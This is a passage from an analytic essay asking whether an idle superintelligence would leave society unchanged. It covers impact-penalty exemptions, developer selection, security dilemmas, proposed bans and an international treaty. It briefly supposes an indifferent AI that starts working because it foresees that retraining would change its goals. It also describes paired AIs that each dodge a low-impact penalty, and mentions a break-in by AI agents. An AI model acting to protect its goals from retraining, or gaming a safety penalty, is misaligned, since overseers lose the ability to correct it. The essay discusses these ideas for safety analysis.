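The simplest way to get useful advice from a system penalized for affecting the world is to exempt its message from the penalty. This blocks every route to influence except the message, which remains as dangerous as any oracle's answer. A more careful version exempts only the system's success at its task. Suppose the system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI picked the winner with one in which a random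 choice happened to do so. A one-in-a-thousand lucky guess is rare but otherwise ordinary, so the AI may make its owners rich but must leave the rest of the world looking normal. Repeated use weakens this safeguard, because three winning picks in a row would happen by chance only once in a billion times, and it is much less clear what an ordinary world would look like after that.

Their boldest example uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One calculates the laser's horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each AI's impact is judged only for the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each can give its half of the answer and still count as having a low impact. Together they save the world, so civilisation does not go on as if they had never existed.

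All these exemptions require somebody to decide which effects are welcome. Dario Amodei and colleagues observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. But to tell welcome effects from unwelcome ones, a system would need to know a good deal about what people value, and impact measures were attractive because they seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

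A superintelligence could be useful on a small scale and still have almost no effect on society, apart from what it cost to build. One that only dated pottery for a single museum would help the curators and change little else, though a far weaker machine could do that job just as well.

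## Would people let an inactive superintelligence stay without effect?

The owners of an inactive superintelligence will have paid for one that works. How they and others respond depends on whether it ever showed what it could do. If it was idle from the first day, it would score zero on every test, and its developers would take it for a failed training run. Few people outside the company would hear of it. But if it proved a few hundred hard theorems and then stopped, people would know what it could do, and many would want it running again.

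### What developers keep

Developers who get an idle system will usually retrain it or start again, and they will stop only when something useful appears. Suppose each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of producing an idle superintelligence, a 19 per cent chance of a useful one and a 1 per cent chance of a harmful one. If the developers discard every idle system, the one they end up with will be harmful in one case out of 20. Making idleness much more common does not change that figure:

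| Idle | Useful | Harmful | Average number of attempts until one is active | Chance that the active one is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |

The extra idle systems only lengthen the wait. If each attempt takes six months, the average wait rises from two and a half years to 25 years. Real developers would learn from their failures, so they would probably succeed sooner.

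An idle system also gives developers little reason to stop. Bostrom distinguishes benign failures from malignant ones, in which a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal does catastrophic damage. According to a summary of his argument published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, he thinks there could be many benign failures. Idleness is about as benign as a failure can be, so they can try again.

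The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, applies similar reasoning to laziness. Its page *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* answers, "Passivity is in tension with usefulness." Another page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, says that even real laziness would not last in an AI that was also good enough to develop miracle cures. A lazy system might also find it easiest to build a harder-working one and hand over the job. That danger applies to a system that does as little as possible to finish its task, but a system that does nothing at all would not build a helper.

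The newer model that took on so much outstanding work in Kozachek and Srivastava's tests may be an early sign of this selection. Its developers may have trained it to take initiative, though its greater ability could also explain the difference.

Developers select a system for what it does, and often cannot tell why it does it. A system that cares only about proofs might design medicines to keep itself running, and its developers would gladly keep it. Indifference to people can therefore survive selection as long as the system does useful work. An indifferent system with lasting goals might even start working because it foresees that its developers would otherwise retrain it and change those goals. The systems most likely to stay idle are those that do not care what happens to them, which are also the easiest to retrain. An idle superintelligence is therefore likely to be a step towards an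 active one, though not necessarily one that cares about people.

### When selection fails

People can't select a more active machine unless they get a second attempt. They might not get one if the first machine came from an accident that nobody could reproduce, or if it cost so much that its backers refused to pay again. Neither obstacle would be likely to last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that cost $100 billion would cost about $1.2 billion four years later. The owners would also still have the original machine, and if they copied it first, they could try as many changes as they liked.

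Secrecy would keep out rivals, investors and the public, but the owners would keep discarding idle versions in private. A secret shared by many people is also hard to keep. If 200 people know about the machine and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling somebody, it has only a 13 per cent chance of staying secret for a year.

The best exception is a case in which every successor also becomes inactive. Suppose developers initially see a 10 per cent chance that all superintelligences become inactive, however they are trained, and think that otherwise each one has an even chance of doing so. After three inactive systems in a row, they should raise that 10 per cent to 47 per cent. After five they should raise it to 78 per cent, and after ten to 99 per cent. By then most developers would give up on superintelligence. But they might well notice that systems become inactive only above a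 certain level of ability, and build the most capable system that stays below it. That system, just short of superintelligence, could then change society.

### Rivals, states, investors and believers

Other people would react to the silent theorem-prover without waiting for its owners to repair it. Suppose a rival company thinks a $50 billion project has a 20 per cent chance of producing a superintelligence worth $200 billion. The expected return is at most $40 billion, so the company doesn't invest. News that somebody has succeeded might raise its estimate of the chance to 60 per cent. Even if the company then expects half of all superintelligences to fall idle and earn nothing, the expected return is $60 billion, so it invests.

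Governments would worry about what the machine might do if it started working again. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the prospect of superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the others. AI is much harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted, so two states could each believe they would win a war. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, though the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat it. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

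Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will get the idle machine working and use it, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Bombing the data centre would do the government 80 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 100, so bombing looks better unless the government comes to think the chance is below 8 per cent. The owner would find it hard to convince the government that the chance is that low. Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, it could be impossible to prove to them that nobody has kept a copy. The files of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state might be attacked even after it had deleted its model.

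Investors and workers would also act early, based on what they expected the superintelligence to do, and the effects could outlast it. If enough students gave up medicine because they expected the machine to replace doctors, there would be a shortage of doctors ten years later, even if the machine never worked again.

Some people might defer to the machine or worship it. A town could ask it whether a dam was safe and take its silence as a yes. We know little about how common this would be, but people can become attached to machines that can't speak. In a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded with such robots within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Those robots offered warmth and touch, however, so the experiment doesn't show that people would become attached to a machine that did nothing at all.

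### The "social singularity"

In all these cases people react to what they expect of the machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that such expectations could by themselves cause a break in the course of society. It distinguishes a technological singularity, in which AI crosses some threshold, from a "social singularity", in which society acts as though the threshold were already close or inevitable. The social singularity could come first, and it might even prevent the technological one.

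Jedlička's argument begins with how people interpret events. A shared fear can come true because people act on it, as in a bank run. Expectations about AI could have larger effects once people organise around them. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing a resistance of people who have lost work or independence to it. Institutions then shape the conflict. Early decisions are hard to reverse, as with Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846. The United States, China and the European Union also have such different laws that AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds. Psychology can strengthen either side, since some people grow attached to AI and others resent anything that seems to limit their freedom.

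He counts reactions such as protests and regulatory delays as a social singularity only if they are strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. This upheaval would happen without an intelligence explosion, and it would not even require a superintelligence to exist.

The evidence is mainly historical. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He describes how printing spread the ideas of the Reformation, and how Marx's predictions became a programme for people who believed them. He sees signs that something similar has begun with AI: hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the industrial action that won American screenwriters rules on the use of AI.

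Most of these examples do not support his point. The Luddites attacked machines that were already in the mills, and the screenwriters bargained over tools that studios could already use. Only the hunger strikers and a few others were trying to stop systems that did not yet exist, and he accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Marx is a better example because his followers acted on a forecast, but they also had long experience of factories.

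The Manhattan Project, which he mentions for a different reason, is a stronger case. Scientists urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. Germany never came close, but their fear led to a weapon that transformed world politics. An idle superintelligence in one country could have the same effect on another.

The theory is also hard to test. Jedlička does not say how to measure when a reaction has become strong enough, and he allows that unrest might take decades to appear, arrive without warning, or strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, so almost any history would fit. In one place he extends the term to reactions to the "actual emergence" of the technology, which blurs the distinction he set out to draw. He presents the paper as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, not as a predictive model,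 and it is convincing on those terms.

### Expectation and politics in 2025 and 2026

Recent politics offers more direct evidence, although people often react to present AI and expected superintelligence at the same time. One way to separate these reactions is to ask whether people would have acted the same way if they had expected AI to stay as it was.

People probably would not ignore even an inactive superintelligence, since some are already trying to prevent one from being built. An open letter of October 2025 demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe, and strong public support. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser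 to Barack Obama. The article also raises the possibility that such warnings feed the excitement about AI. A warning that a product could overpower humanity might well attract investors to the companies making it.

Legislators then proposed bans. Alex Sobel introduced a British bill on 8 September 2026. Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, describes it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as the first bill in the world to prohibit superintelligence. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies supported the American bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

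The odds may have improved since then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban to top their agenda. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But neither the House nor the Senate version has left committee, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

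Other reactions concern present systems. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and would have had the same worries if AI had stopped improving that day. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because of what the model could already do in a cyberattack, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

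Many calls for restraint respond both to what AI has already done and to what it might do. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development after two events that Miotti recounts, the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about future superintelligence. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint in September. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 letter, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* but wanted practical measures. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign by popular online creators for a global slowdown, cites scams and faked videos as well as the fear that AI could end humanity.

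Spending is the case where the effects of today's AI are hardest to separate from the effects of expecting something far more capable. Spending on AI hardware is growing fast although nobody has a superintelligence yet. Part of it serves today's customers, but TechRadar observes that the companies' valuations depend on expected breakthroughs. A data centre built for present demand looks the same as one built in the hope of those breakthroughs.

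Expectations about AI have therefore had a large effect on politics, and probably on where money goes, but in opposite directions. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, and Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. People who want to race and people who want a ban expect AI to become about equally powerful. It is hard to tell whether that expectation has sped up or slowed down AI's arrival, and so whether it has redirected development in Jedlička's sense. All this happened before any superintelligence existed, so one that had demonstrated its abilities and then become inactive would presumably cause a larger reaction.

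### An enforced ban

A society that wanted an idle superintelligence to have no effect might forbid anyone to use it. Under the American bill, the government could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Officials would first have to identify these systems. The bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system surpasses people in most fields, and inspectors could not measure that while the system was idle.

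Stopping people from using a machine is also much harder than stopping them from building it. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but that a few are enough to run it. Governments can watch a few giant data centres more easily than every place that holds a handful of chips.

For that reason most proposals aim to prevent superintelligence from being built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It has four main parts:

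- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and training above 10²² needs approval and monitoring. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴.
- Governments track down existing AI chips and follow new ones from the factory. No one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on methods that lead towards superintelligence. Interviews and whistleblowers help to expose violations.
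- Members put pressure on countries that refuse to comply, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and may go on to disrupt their projects.

The limit on chips would fail without the limit on research. If the computing needed keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a single chip could do more than 16 could at the start, and governments would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing at which a given control stops working. Research is harder to inspect than hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check on it, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

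Daily life under such a treaty might be quite familiar, since people could keep the AI they already have and companies could go on developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The institutions would be less familiar, because inspectors would have continuing access to data centres, governments would keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance the field, and some countries might act against laboratories in others. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They think a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people is the greater danger to freedom, which is plausible, though the ban, and with it the risk of abuse, might have to last for decades. Such a society could avoid an upheaval, but the effort to prevent superintelligence would still have changed it.

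### Non-use and disbelief

People might instead own a superintelligence and choose not to use it. One owner could do that fairly easily. But if ten governments each had one, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of using it, the chance that none would use it for twenty years would be less than 2 per cent. Each government would be giving up cures, profits and military advantages, and would have to trust the others to do the same.

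Even if people never used a superintelligence, its existence might change society a great deal. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet states have spent fortunes on the weapons, formed alliances around them and come close to disaster over them. An unused superintelligence would have little effect only if nobody planned for the possibility that someone would use it.

The machine would come much closer to having no effect on society if nobody believed it was a superintelligence. Investors would then have no reason to move their money, and rival governments would have no reason to bomb it. Such disbelief is quite likely if the machine was idle from the start, and it would not need a police force or treaty to maintain it. It is much less likely if the machine has shown its abilities, because a single good demonstration can convince many people. If only some people believe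 it is a superintelligence, they have a strong reason to get hold of it while the others ignore it.

Society would then differ from one without the machine mainly in having spent money and electricity on a training run that everyone thinks failed. But the developers would also think it failed, so they would probably start another.
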